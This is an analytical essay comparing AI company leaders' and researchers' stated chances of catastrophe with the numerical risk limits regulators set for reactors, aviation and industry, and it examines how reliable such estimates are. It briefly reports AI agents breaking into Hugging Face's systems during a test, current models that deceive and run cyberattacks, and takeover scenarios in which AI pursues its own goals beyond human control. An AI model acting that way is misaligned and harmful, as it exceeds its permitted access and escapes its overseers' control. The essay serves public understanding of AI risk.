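# AI company leaders' stated chances of catastrophe compared with the risk limits society sets for other technologies

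## The comparison and the argument drawn from it

Governments limit how much danger a technology may impose on the people around it. For some technologies, such as nuclear reactors, airliners and chemical plants, they set a numerical limit on how often a given kind of accident may happen. Several leaders of frontier developers, the companies building AI systems at or near the most capable level, have publicly estimated the chance that AI leads to catastrophe. Their estimates, often called "p(doom)", run from about 10 to 25 percent. These figures look enormous next to the limits for reactors and airliners, and some critics conclude that no company at the frontier can count as acceptably safe.

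The comparison reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Researchers had left AI companies with such warnings before, as Fortune (2026) pointed out, but this time colleagues still at the company publicly agreed. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent and added that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Hubinger also considers the current risk low, according to Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (2026), so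 his estimate concerns future systems.

A second article, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, applied the figure to aviation. In its hypothetical, Boeing's head of safety tells you before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe and that Boeing does not know how to make it safe. Axios remarked that almost nobody would accept such odds from a plane, a drug or a reactor. The warning is about future aircraft, not the one about to take off, so the analogy matches Hubinger's distinction between present and future systems.

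According to The New World, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, notes that society accepts a one-in-a-million annual risk of a nuclear meltdown. He suggests that it might accept a one-in-100-million risk of extinction from AI, which is about the risk from an asteroid. Some AI chief executives acknowledge a risk closer to one in ten, which by Russell's reckoning is ten million times too high.

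### The argument in steps

Written out, the reasoning has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Leaders of frontier developers put the chance of catastrophe at ten percent or more. (This fails if they meant something milder than catastrophe, or if their numbers express unease and not an estimate that anyone should act on.)
2. Society's limits for dangerous technologies are thousands to millions of times lower. (This fails if the gap closes once both numbers refer to the same harm, over the same time, to the same people.)
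3. Those limits apply to AI. (This fails if the limits make sense only for the industries that regulators wrote them for, or if AI's benefits entitle it to a looser one.)
4. The risk counts against each developer. (This fails if the danger would be much the same without any one company, so that its marginal risk, the difference it makes to the total, is small.)
5. So no frontier developer is acceptably safe. (This fails, even with the premises granted, if "acceptably safe" means something other than "below the limit".)

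The argument draws a conclusion about how safe the companies are from Premise 1, which is about what certain people believe. Axios supports this step by arguing that it would be reckless to ignore these people, because they see models that the public has not seen. But Axios also concedes that outsiders cannot validate the warnings, and that people inside a laboratory can use "10 percent" as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

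A reader who distrusts the number can still judge the developers by it. If a company's own leaders believe there is a ten percent chance of catastrophe, they can hardly defend their conduct by saying the true figure is probably tiny. This version of the argument applies only to people who hold that belief, and not to someone like the AI researcher Yann LeCun, for whom *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists a figure of under 0.01 percent.

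Russell's own proposal depends least on the leaders' estimates. It would require a developer to show, before releasing a product, that the risk of losing control of it is below a defined threshold. Doubt about the ten percent figure would not help the developer, because a company that cannot estimate its risk cannot show that the risk is low. Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), takes a similar approach. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), the main account of how HSE makes decisions, states that absence of evidence of risk does not count as evidence that the risk is absent.

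### Risk, limits and the three bands

HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for the regulator's new staff, starts its examples of hazards with water on a staircase, which is a hazard because somebody could slip on it. The risk combines the likelihood of a slip with a measure of how bad the result would be, and HSE tells its staff that the word "risk" makes no sense without both. A puddle at the top of a stone stairwell is a much greater risk than an equally slippery one on the bottom step, because the fall could be much worse.

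*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) both apply this two-part definition, taken from an international safety standard, to AI. Some risk standards count possible gains as part of "risk". Koessler and colleagues leave gains out of the measurement and consider them afterwards, when someone has to choose how much risk to accept. This order matters because a developer that subtracts AI's benefits before reporting its risk has already made part of the choice that belongs to whoever sets the limit.

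A risk limit is a probability of a specified harm, per unit of time or activity, above which a regulator treats the activity as unacceptable. Suppose the wet staircase belongs to a block of flats, and its landlord answers to a regulator. The limit might be that no resident should face more than a one in 10,000 chance per year of dying on the stairs. (HSE draws its upper line for members of the public at that level.)

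This is a limit on individual risk, the chance per year that an activity kills one particular person. Regulators tend to choose someone who faces the highest risk. For a nuclear plant, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation considers a hypothetical person living on the site boundary (*Risk-informed regulatory decision-making*, 2024). For the staircase, it might be an unsteady tenant on the top floor who goes out several times a day.

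Societal risk is the chance per year that an activity kills many people at once. A cracked stair landing in an apartment building may add very little to any one tenant's risk, but it could kill forty people if it collapses during a fire drill. Regulators often show societal risk on an F-N curve, a graph of how often (F) accidents that kill N or more people may happen. HSE considers both individual and societal risk because a low average risk to each person can still add up to a total that the public will not accept. It gives the example of public reaction to a railway disaster.

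HSE sorts risks into three bands, using a scheme it first published in 1988 and has not changed since. Risks in the top band are unacceptable whatever the benefits of the activity, which must change or stop unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it. Risks in the bottom band are broadly acceptable, and the regulator does not usually press for further reductions. Risks in the middle band are tolerable, which means that people accept them for the benefits of the activity, provided they are kept as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

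ALARP means that whoever creates a risk must keep reducing it until the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The landlord has to fit a handrail and grip strips, but does not have to rebuild the whole stairwell to spare the tenants a few bruised knees. The test is deliberately weighted towards safety, so a measure can be compulsory even when it costs more than its benefit. For high risks, ONR starts from a cost-to-benefit ratio of about ten when judging gross disproportion. The duty also applies below the lower line, so a landlord whose stairs are already very safe must still take a cheap precaution.

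The word "acceptably" in the conclusion is a problem because regulators also recognise a band of tolerable risk, and ONR states that "tolerability does not mean acceptability". HSE sets the line between tolerable and broadly acceptable individual risk at one in a million per year, and observes that many things people do willingly, including air travel, reach or exceed it. An activity above that line can still be allowed. The limit beyond which risk to members of the public is ruled out is a hundred times higher, and an argument for calling developers unacceptable has to use that limit. The higher limit may not help developers much, however, when their leaders speak of a ten percent chance of catastrophe.

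The argument holds developers to an absolute standard, under which each developer's risk must be below a fixed limit, whatever other developers do. Similarly, a landlord cannot defend unsafe stairs by saying that the ones next door are worse. When inspectors from the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) judge whether a nuclear operator has reduced its risk to as low as reasonably practicable, they consider only what that operator controls. But before deciding what action to take, ONR may also consider whether stopping work at one site would raise the risk at another. A safety regulator might therefore consider a developer's claim that "if we stop, someone worse takes over", but not as proof that the developer's own risk is low enough.

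Some critics of talk about AI doom support premise 3. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI in military and safety-critical systems must meet the established risk thresholds, and that AI companies should not choose their own. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found probabilistic risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy the technologist's job ends with measuring the risk, and society decides how much of it to bear. But Khlaaf and Myers West also call existential risk from AI speculative, and they accuse the industry of using it, along with talk of an arms race, to loosen the thresholds. They are therefore very unlikely to base an argument on premise 1.

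Some of the regulators' own statements support objections to the comparison. HSE describes its numerical limits as guidelines to be applied with common sense. It says that its criteria for accidents with many deaths apply directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. HSE also accepts that people may tolerate different risks in war than in peace, which lends some support to those who cite a race with China. In its document on nuclear risk, HSE says that the limits are not exactly the same for every industry.

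These are stronger reasons to expect a different number for AI than to have no number, because HSE says in the same passage that the need to know the risks and the limits for regulating them is "invariable". Not all the differences favour AI. HSE recognises that society rejects some hazards, however unlikely, because their consequences are too extreme, and human extinction is an obvious candidate.

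### Event, period and exposed population

Suppose each walk down the wet staircase carries a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal fall. A resident who goes down 1,000 times a year, or about three times a day, then has roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying there that year. If a hundred residents do the same, the chance that at least one of them dies there that year is 1 − (1 − 0.001)^100, or about one in ten.

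A landlord who advertises a risk of "one in a million" and a tenant who complains of "ten percent" can both be right about the same stairs, because the two figures measure different things. Dividing the second by the first gives 100,000, but that ratio is meaningless. A longer period makes the comparison even more misleading, since the chance of at least one death rises to about 63 percent over ten years even if the stairs stay the same.

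Comparing two probabilities of harm requires knowing the event, the period (or amount of activity) and the exposed population for each. Regulators use different units. Koessler and colleagues quote an American aviation limit per flight-hour beside a British nuclear limit per plant-year, and nobody can rank the two without knowing how long aircraft fly and how many people each accident would affect.

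Hubinger's figure is fairly complete by this measure. The event is the death of all humans, the period is a decade, and the exposed population is everyone. Other leaders' figures are less precise. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has spoken of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". Axios quotes this figure without a date, and it may or may not include extinction. Russell's factor of ten million has a related weakness, because the meltdown risk is annual and the executives' one in ten, as The New World reports it, has no period. Russell more broadly advises setting an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence, according to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*. Doing so would at least define the event.

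The Boeing comparison is ambiguous in the same way. A one-in-ten chance would be a very good safety record if "ends in catastrophe" means that one aircraft of the new type crashes at some point in thirty years of service. But if it means that each passenger has a one-in-ten chance of dying on each flight, no airline could sell tickets.

Estimates may also differ in the precautions they assume. Maxwell's summary attaches a condition to Hubinger's ten percent, "without proper safeguards", that is missing from the statement Axios quotes. A regulator needs to know how much risk remains with safeguards in place, and an estimate that assumes they are absent doesn't measure that, even if it is accurate.

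## What AI company leaders have said about the chance of catastrophe

Most of the chief executives' figures come from quick answers to interviewers, on stage or on podcasts. The executives rarely define the event they are estimating, and reporters have often supplied their own definition. Some researchers and board members have been more exact.

### Dario Amodei's figures

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a number for the risk from AI at least four times since 2023. At a Fortune conference in July of that year, he sorted AI's risks by how soon they might arrive. He said that bias and misinformation were already here, and that in a couple of years people might use better models to do "very bad things" with science and biology. Further off, AI systems that act on their own might become hard to stop, with existential risk as the extreme case. When the interviewer then asked whether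 he was an optimist or a pessimist, Amodei guessed that things would go really well but saw a risk, "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong", as Oreskovic (2023) reported in *A.I. could become too independent for us to control*. "This" might mean the existential risk or everything he had just listed.

Later in 2023 he was more specific, putting the "chance that something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at between 10 and 25 percent, as quoted in Newcomer, a newsletter about technology start-ups. His description excludes ordinary trouble but doesn't require human extinction. A war that killed a billion people and wrecked the world economy would surely count.

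The 25 percent figure dates from 17 September 2025, when Axios chief executive Jim VandeHei interviewed Amodei at a summit in Washington and asked for his p(doom). Axios' *Amodei on AI* explains the term as the probability that AI destroys humanity. Amodei said he hated the term, but gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that they go "really, really well". The two add up to 100, which leaves no room for a mixed outcome, such as AI curing several diseases but putting a third of office workers out of a job. He was probably dividing the future roughly into good and bad, and some of the bad outcomes may be much less severe than extinction.

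TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* restated the remark as a 25 percent chance of a "society-ending disaster". It then gave its own interpretation of what Amodei meant, which covers more than the end of society: threats to societal systems, existential risks, badly misused AI and runaway outcomes.

In a Bloomberg interview in June 2026, Amodei repeated the 10 to 25 percent range he gave in 2023. The summary published with the transcript, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), describes the event as "civilizational collapse". Amodei also argued that Anthropic lowers the probability more than it raises it. He described AI as "getting to be a bigger and bigger risk", but his range has stayed the same, so either something has offset the growing danger or he has not revised the number.

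### Musk, Pichai and the missing numbers

Elon Musk's estimate of the risk that AI destroys the world usually appears as 20 percent. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, a June 2025 column, reported that he had put it "as high as 20%". A later Axios explainer, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, gave his estimate as "around 20%", which presents the top of a range as a best guess.

Musk said at the Abundance Summit, a technology conference, in March 2024 that there was some chance AI would end humanity, and that Geoffrey Hinton was probably right to put it at about 10 or 20 percent. Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to develop neural networks, left Google in 2023. He calls such numbers wild guesses. Articles often present the two men's figures as separate estimates, but Musk was at least partly repeating Hinton. Some lists attribute a figure above 20 percent to Musk. Unless a list gives the date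 and his words, readers can't tell what event he had in mind, so the documented range is safer to quote.

The 10 percent estimate often attributed to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, came from Lex Fridman, the podcaster interviewing him. In the exchange, as Axios reports it, Pichai called himself optimistic about the p(doom) scenarios but said that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". He argued that the higher the risk gets, the more likely humanity is to rally and prevent the catastrophe. Fridman then gave his own p(doom) as about 10 percent. Pichai's "pretty high" therefore describes the danger before anyone responds to it, and is not his forecast of catastrophe, because he expects the response to work.

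The same column makes a second mistake by treating an estimate of catastrophe as an estimate of extinction. It cites Amodei's 10 to 25 percent, then says the makers of AI see a chance of one in ten, maybe one in five, that it "wipes away our species". Amodei's range covers all catastrophes on the scale of civilization, including extinction, so his probability of extinction can't be higher than the range and could be far below it.

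Other leaders of frontier developers have mostly described the risk in words rather than percentages. In February 2015, some months before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He ranked AI above other threats but did not estimate how large any of them was. In November 2023 he told an interviewer that he did not think we would all go extinct and that "it's going to be great". In September 2026 he told Axios that the models were becoming superhuman in many of their capabilities and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters".

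Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, declined to give a number when Fridman asked him in July 2025, because he thought it would imply more precision than anyone has. He called the risk non-zero and probably not negligible. Speaking together at Davos in 2026, Hassabis and Amodei both rejected extreme "doomer" scenarios but accepted that increasingly autonomous AI brings real risks, according to dig.watch's *The Day After AGI*. Amodei evidently does not think putting the chance at up to 25 percent makes him a doomer. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he uses the word for people who believe doom is inevitable or who think about AI risk in a quasi-religious way.

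Shane Legg, another founder of DeepMind, gave figures in a 2011 interview for the online forum LessWrong. Asked about the chance of human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI, Legg answered "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that nobody had a good estimate. The event and the period are clear, although the period only starts once human-level AI exists. But the range is too wide to be much of an estimate, and Legg gave it fifteen years ago.

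### Leaders who reject the worry

Several heads of large technology companies think fear of an AI catastrophe is misplaced. One is Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, makes most of the chips used to train advanced models. When a New Yorker writer described his dread of AI to Huang in 2023, Huang replied, "I know how it works, so there's nothing there," and compared the technology to a microwave oven. However, at a public event described in the same profile, he said that no AI should be able to learn without a human in the loop.

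In 2016 an interviewer asked Mark Zuckerberg of Meta whether the fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, and he chose "more hysterical". He later said that nothing Meta or its rivals would be working on in the next year came close to posing an existential risk. This narrower claim was compatible with almost everything the worried leaders were saying at the time, because they were concerned about later systems. Yann LeCun, who has left Meta and founded AMI Labs, goes further. Axios reports that he considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" and calls any estimate a wild guess.

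The first premise of the argument against the developers is therefore true of only some leaders. Zuckerberg's company trains its own large models, but critics can't accuse him of building something he believes has a ten percent chance of killing everyone, so they would need evidence about the risk itself.

### Researchers and board members

Jacob Coxon's resignation post, which Maxwell quotes, gave a deadline of the end of the decade but no probability. Coxon added that executives soften their phrasing for the press but express fear in private. If so, their public estimates understate the risk that some of them see.

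Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote, in the post that Maxwell reproduces. Hubinger's decade ends in about 2036 and Coxon's deadline is about 2030, so the reply supports Coxon's fear but not his date. Hubinger's post does not say that his figure assumes safeguards are missing. The phrase "without proper safeguards" is Maxwell's.

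Some headlines also made it unclear what event the probability described. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* combines a number from one of Hubinger's sentences with a "could" from another. Read literally, the headline gives the chance that AI will be *able* to kill everyone, which is a much weaker claim than a chance that it will do so. Hubinger's post is most naturally read as making the stronger claim. He did not explain how it would happen, as the BBC report excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) points out.

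Paul Christiano has given more estimates, and they are easier to confuse. He led alignment research at OpenAI, where he helped invent the method of training models on human feedback. In 2023, after leaving, he put the chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die at 10 to 20 percent, according to Bove (2023), *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'*. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit behind the company, and its safety committee. Two months later he gave three more estimates within about a week.

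Christiano began a series of lectures in Toronto by saying that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years, which he called his most important sentence. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) gives his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue goals of their own and "call the shots", and a person could do no more to stop them than a private citizen could to stop the US military. Christiano said that if developers go as fast as they can, a takeover in that period is "something like a coin flip". He hopes the real chance is lower, because governments may slow things down. He thinks it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during a takeover or soon after it, but he also discusses what would be lost if they survived.

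Christiano's second figure, also from Toronto, was "maybe 20 percent" for a wider set of harms within one year. It is the chance that misaligned AI keeps you from going about life normally because you are dead, enslaved or caught up in the collateral damage. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes this correctly but opens with even odds "over the next year or so". In Wells' account, the even odds cover three years and apply only to the fastest path. Wilkins also describes AI accidents becoming the most likely cause of death "in a matter of months", but Christiano gave no date when he told his audience that an AI accident was the most likely reason most of them would die.

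The third figure comes from *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a podcast interview published on 16 November. Patel asked about the risk that AI takes over or disempowers humanity within the next six to twelve months. Christiano answered that it looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year", and significantly higher than 10 percent if developers proceed at full speed without precautions. He said he was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI's board.

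Constantin's (2026) headline, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, is a fair summary but makes the answer sound more exact than it was. Christiano was choosing between two orders of magnitude, and someone who believed the risk was 5 percent might well have chosen the same one. His answer is consistent with the 20 percent from Toronto, because only the 20 percent includes harm on the way to a takeover or from a failed one.

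| Speaker and role at the time | Date | Number | Event | Period | Condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Company leaders** | | | | | | |
| Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | 2011 | "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | human extinction | within a year of human-level AI | human-level AI exists | LessWrong interview |
| Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | July 2023 | "maybe 10% or 20%" | "this will go wrong" | none | none | Oreskovic |
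| Amodei | later in 2023 | 10–25% | catastrophe on the scale of civilization | none | none | Newcomer |
| Musk, head of xAI | March 2024 | about 10 or 20% | AI ends humanity | none | none | Abundance Summit |
| Pichai, chief executive of Google | June 2025 | none ("pretty high") | p(doom) scenarios | none | before humanity responds | Axios |
| Amodei | September 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none | none | Axios |
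| Amodei | June 2026 | 10–25% | civilizational collapse | none | none | *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* |
| **Researchers and board members** | | | | | | |
| Christiano, formerly of OpenAI | May 2023 | 10–20% | AI takeover, many or most humans dead | none | none | Bove |
| Hubinger, alignment lead at Anthropic | September 2026 | over 10% | all humans killed | ten years | none | Maxwell |
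| Christiano, OpenAI Foundation board | November 2026 | "something like a coin flip" | AI takeover | three years | fastest possible development | Wells |
| Christiano | November 2026 | "maybe 20 percent" | death, enslavement or collateral damage | one year | none | Wilkins |
| Christiano | November 2026 | nearer 10% than 1% | AI takeover | one year | higher without precautions | Patel |

### Which estimate can be compared with a risk limit

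The chief executives did not say what period their figures cover. This can change a comparison by a factor of ten, because a 10 percent chance spread evenly over a decade is about 1 percent a year, while over a century it is about 0.1 percent. Amodei may have had the next ten years in mind, or the whole transition to a world with very powerful AI, however long it takes. Musk did specify the event, the end of humanity, but not the period.

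Christiano's one-year figures cover the same period as regulators' limits, but they are harder to compare on deaths. A limit for a chemical plant concerns people killed, while the AI takeover he describes might kill most of humanity or leave it alive but powerless. He calls many deaths "reasonably likely", which is too vague to convert his chance of takeover into a chance of death. His coin-flip figure is for the worst case he considered, a policy of maximum speed that he hopes governments will prevent, so quoting it as his forecast is misleading.

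Hubinger's estimate is the most suitable because it specifies both an event and a period and sets no condition about policy or safeguards. It therefore presumably allows for whatever precautions he expects people to take. He gives only a lower bound, but the argument against the developers only requires the risk to be at least that high. Hubinger considers the risk from current models low, so most of his 10 percent must fall in the later years, and an even yearly average would overstate the danger this year. He also leads a research team, not a company, so his estimate can't support a claim that a frontier developer's chief executive expects extinction with a stated probability by a stated date.

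### What the leaders say should follow

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Legg signed it, as did Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. But Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told Wired the following month that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving.

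The statement mentions extinction without giving a probability, and the 10 to 25 percent chance Amodei has given in interviews is for something broader than extinction. A writer who combines the two can easily mistake his figure for a probability of extinction, which neither source supports. The signatures do establish that the heads of three frontier developers considered extinction likely enough to deserve governments' attention. The statement did not commit them to any particular action on their own products.

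Axios reports that after releasing the model Grok 4 in July 2025, Musk said AI would most likely turn out well. He also said he was somewhat reconciled to the possibility that it would not, because "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". Billions of other people who have not accepted this risk would also be exposed to it.

Amodei made his most definite proposal in September 2026, days after the posts by Coxon and Hubinger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He saw little sense in a pause in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Today's models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could use a delay to study such behaviour. He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

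Amodei changed his mind partly because AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The other reason was that a group of OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, during a test. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. He calls such damage "catastrophic", which is another reason not to take the word to mean extinction when he uses it.

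Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they could check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic immediately committed to this step. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei explicitly says that none of this means halting the training of models.

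Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's plan. Karpf accepts that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but he objects to letting the industry police itself, especially at the suggestion of Amodei, whose company is winning and is about to sell shares to the public. This is a good objection to the voluntary parts of the plan, but Amodei also calls on governments to make the first step compulsory for his competitors and concedes that the second will need government support.

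In November he returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes principles for legislation, including compulsory risk assessments and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers build the technology and how well societies govern it. He considers it fundamentally wrong to imagine building AI as rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. With the right choices, he writes, the risks can become "very small".

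This can be reconciled with his estimate of 10 to 25 percent if that estimate averages over good and bad choices. Suppose the right choices would cut the risk to 1 percent, and the wrong ones would make catastrophe certain. An overall risk of 10 percent would then mean about a 9 percent chance that people choose wrongly, and an overall risk of 25 percent would mean about a 24 percent chance. If wrong choices led to catastrophe only half the time, that chance would have to be roughly twice as high. So unless Amodei has lowered his estimate since June, he must think there is a substantial chance that his own company, its competitors or their governments will choose wrongly.

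Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. This is the weak point for a comparison with risk limits, because a regulator would want to see the reasons for believing that the right choices reduce the risk that much. Hubinger, who works on aligning superintelligence at Anthropic, Amodei's own company, says that the company has no plan yet for doing so. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, but a company could keep that promise while believing that the chance of catastrophe was 10 or even 50 percent.

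Christiano told Patel that developers should stop improving their training algorithms now, until they can protect them from theft. Otherwise, if a company later slowed down for safety, a thief might use its methods to get ahead. Constantin reports that Christiano expects the security fixes to take months, possibly up to twelve, and admits that few people share his view.

He has also come closer than any chief executive to accepting the argument's conclusion. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control "to an acceptable level". He did not say what level he would accept. He joined because he believed that OpenAI could still reduce the risk significantly, and he asked the rest of the world to judge OpenAI and every other developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

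## How much weight the stated probabilities can bear

An airline's accident rate and Evan Hubinger's "more than 10 percent" are both probabilities, but people arrive at them differently. The accident rate is a frequency, the number of crashes divided by the number of flights. A landlord with thousands of similar staircases and good records could calculate the rate of fatal falls the same way.

A new design of staircase has no accident records, but an engineer can still estimate its risk from how often its parts fail. Suppose people only fall when the stairs are dark. If the main light fails on one night in 50, and the emergency light then fails to come on one time in 100, the stairs will be dark on about one night in 5,000. Engineers set out this reasoning in a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The accuracy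 of the estimate depends on how well the engineer knows the building. If both lights run off the same fuse, they will tend to fail together, and the stairs will be dark far more often than estimated.

A subjective probability measures how strongly somebody believes something. Someone who puts the chance of rain at 10 percent should think $10 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains. A weather forecaster's probabilities are useful because anyone can check whether it rains on about a tenth of the days when she says 10 percent. But people can also give a subjective probability without any evidence, and nobody can tell that from the number alone.

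The AI leaders' numbers are subjective probabilities. Amodei, Musk and Hubinger gave theirs without a count of past cases or a model of how failures might combine. The risk from asteroids, which Stuart Russell uses as a yardstick for AI, is based on much more evidence, as Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) explain in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin the world's harvests. So when Russell finds the executives' figure ten million times too high, he is comparing a subjective estimate with one that is much closer to a measurement.

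### The case against using them

Narayanan and Kapoor, two Princeton researchers, object to governments acting on forecasts of extinction from AI, though not to people making them. They argue that a state owes people an explanation when it restricts what they may build, and that a probability alone isn't an explanation. In the same way, we would ask for evidence if somebody announced an 80 percent chance that aliens will land within ten years.

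An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. People have tried to estimate the risk of extinction by AI by comparing it with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. There is also no accepted theory from which to calculate the probability. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it must match the human brain, but even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control such an AI.

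The estimates therefore rest on judgement, which people usually check by looking at past forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this doesn't work for rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. Under a common scoring rule, each would have to make around a hundred million forecasts before anyone could confidently tell which was better. They conclude that nobody could detect a habit of exaggerating rare dangers.

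This claim is too strong, because the example mixes the rare events with many ordinary ones. Someone who gave a 1 percent chance to 500 separate events, each with a true chance of one in a million, would expect about five to happen and would almost certainly see none. The exaggeration would be fairly obvious. The difficulty with an AI takeover is that nobody has 500 similar events to practise on.

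Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates run high, because people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and because a high p(doom) can signal commitment among those who work on AI safety. They mention that there are also reasons for forecasters to err on the low side, but set these aside because they think the burden of proof falls on whoever wants restrictions. Their essay therefore can't establish whether the estimates are too high or too low overall. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) suggests that career choice could also bias researchers' estimates downward, since someone who expected AI to end in disaster might well have gone into another field.

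The journalist Amanda Shendruk made the case more bluntly a week after Hubinger's post, in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026). She calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and contrasts it with the odds of dying in a plane crash, which rest on a century of safety data. She argues that averaging many experts' hunches doesn't help, because the average has no more evidence behind it than the individual hunches do. She is right about where the numbers come from, but she gives Hubinger's deadline as 2030 instead of about 2036, which would make his claim considerably more alarming.

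Sebastian Benthall is troubled more by how unclear the event is than by the percentage assigned to it. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* (Benthall, 2026), he treats risk as the product of a hazard, what is exposed to it, and how vulnerable that is. The exposure is clear enough if the worry is extinction, though he asks what could count as "similarly bad". The hazard is much less clear, since "AI" covers everything from a spam filter to a swarm of autonomous agents. To judge the vulnerability, we would need to know how the AI kills people. In one common story, it helps somebody design a virus, but then the direct hazard is the virus, and AI researchers are not the experts on viruses.

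Benthall adds that if such a virus is possible, somebody might later invent it without AI. The delay would still matter to the people alive in the meantime, and it would also matter under a limit on yearly risk. His main complaint is harder to answer, because he is in effect asking for a fault tree, which the leaders have not supplied.

The executives' estimates are all round numbers (10, 20 or 25 percent), which matters because people who think in whole percentages may find it hard to express a very small chance. AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) cites a forecasting study in which researchers mentioned some rare events, such as death by lightning, and then asked respondents for the odds of extinction as one in some number. These respondents' estimates were nearly a million times lower than those other people had given as percentages. Katja Grace, who wrote the FAQ, replies that researchers have seen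 this effect only once, and that somebody who means one in a million would more naturally write 0 or 1 percent than 5. Her second point applies even more strongly to 25 percent.

### What researchers and forecasters estimate

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known survey of AI researchers, which collected answers in late 2023 from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. One question asked for the probability that AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kestin and Soares report that the 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is much higher because some respondents gave very large figures.

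The 5 percent chance that researchers gave in the survey covers both human extinction and people permanently losing control of their future. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts that headlines reported it as the chance of AI wiping out humanity. People who have lost control of their future may still be alive, so nobody can compare the figure directly with a limit on deaths. Grace concedes that extinction may account for only a small part of it.

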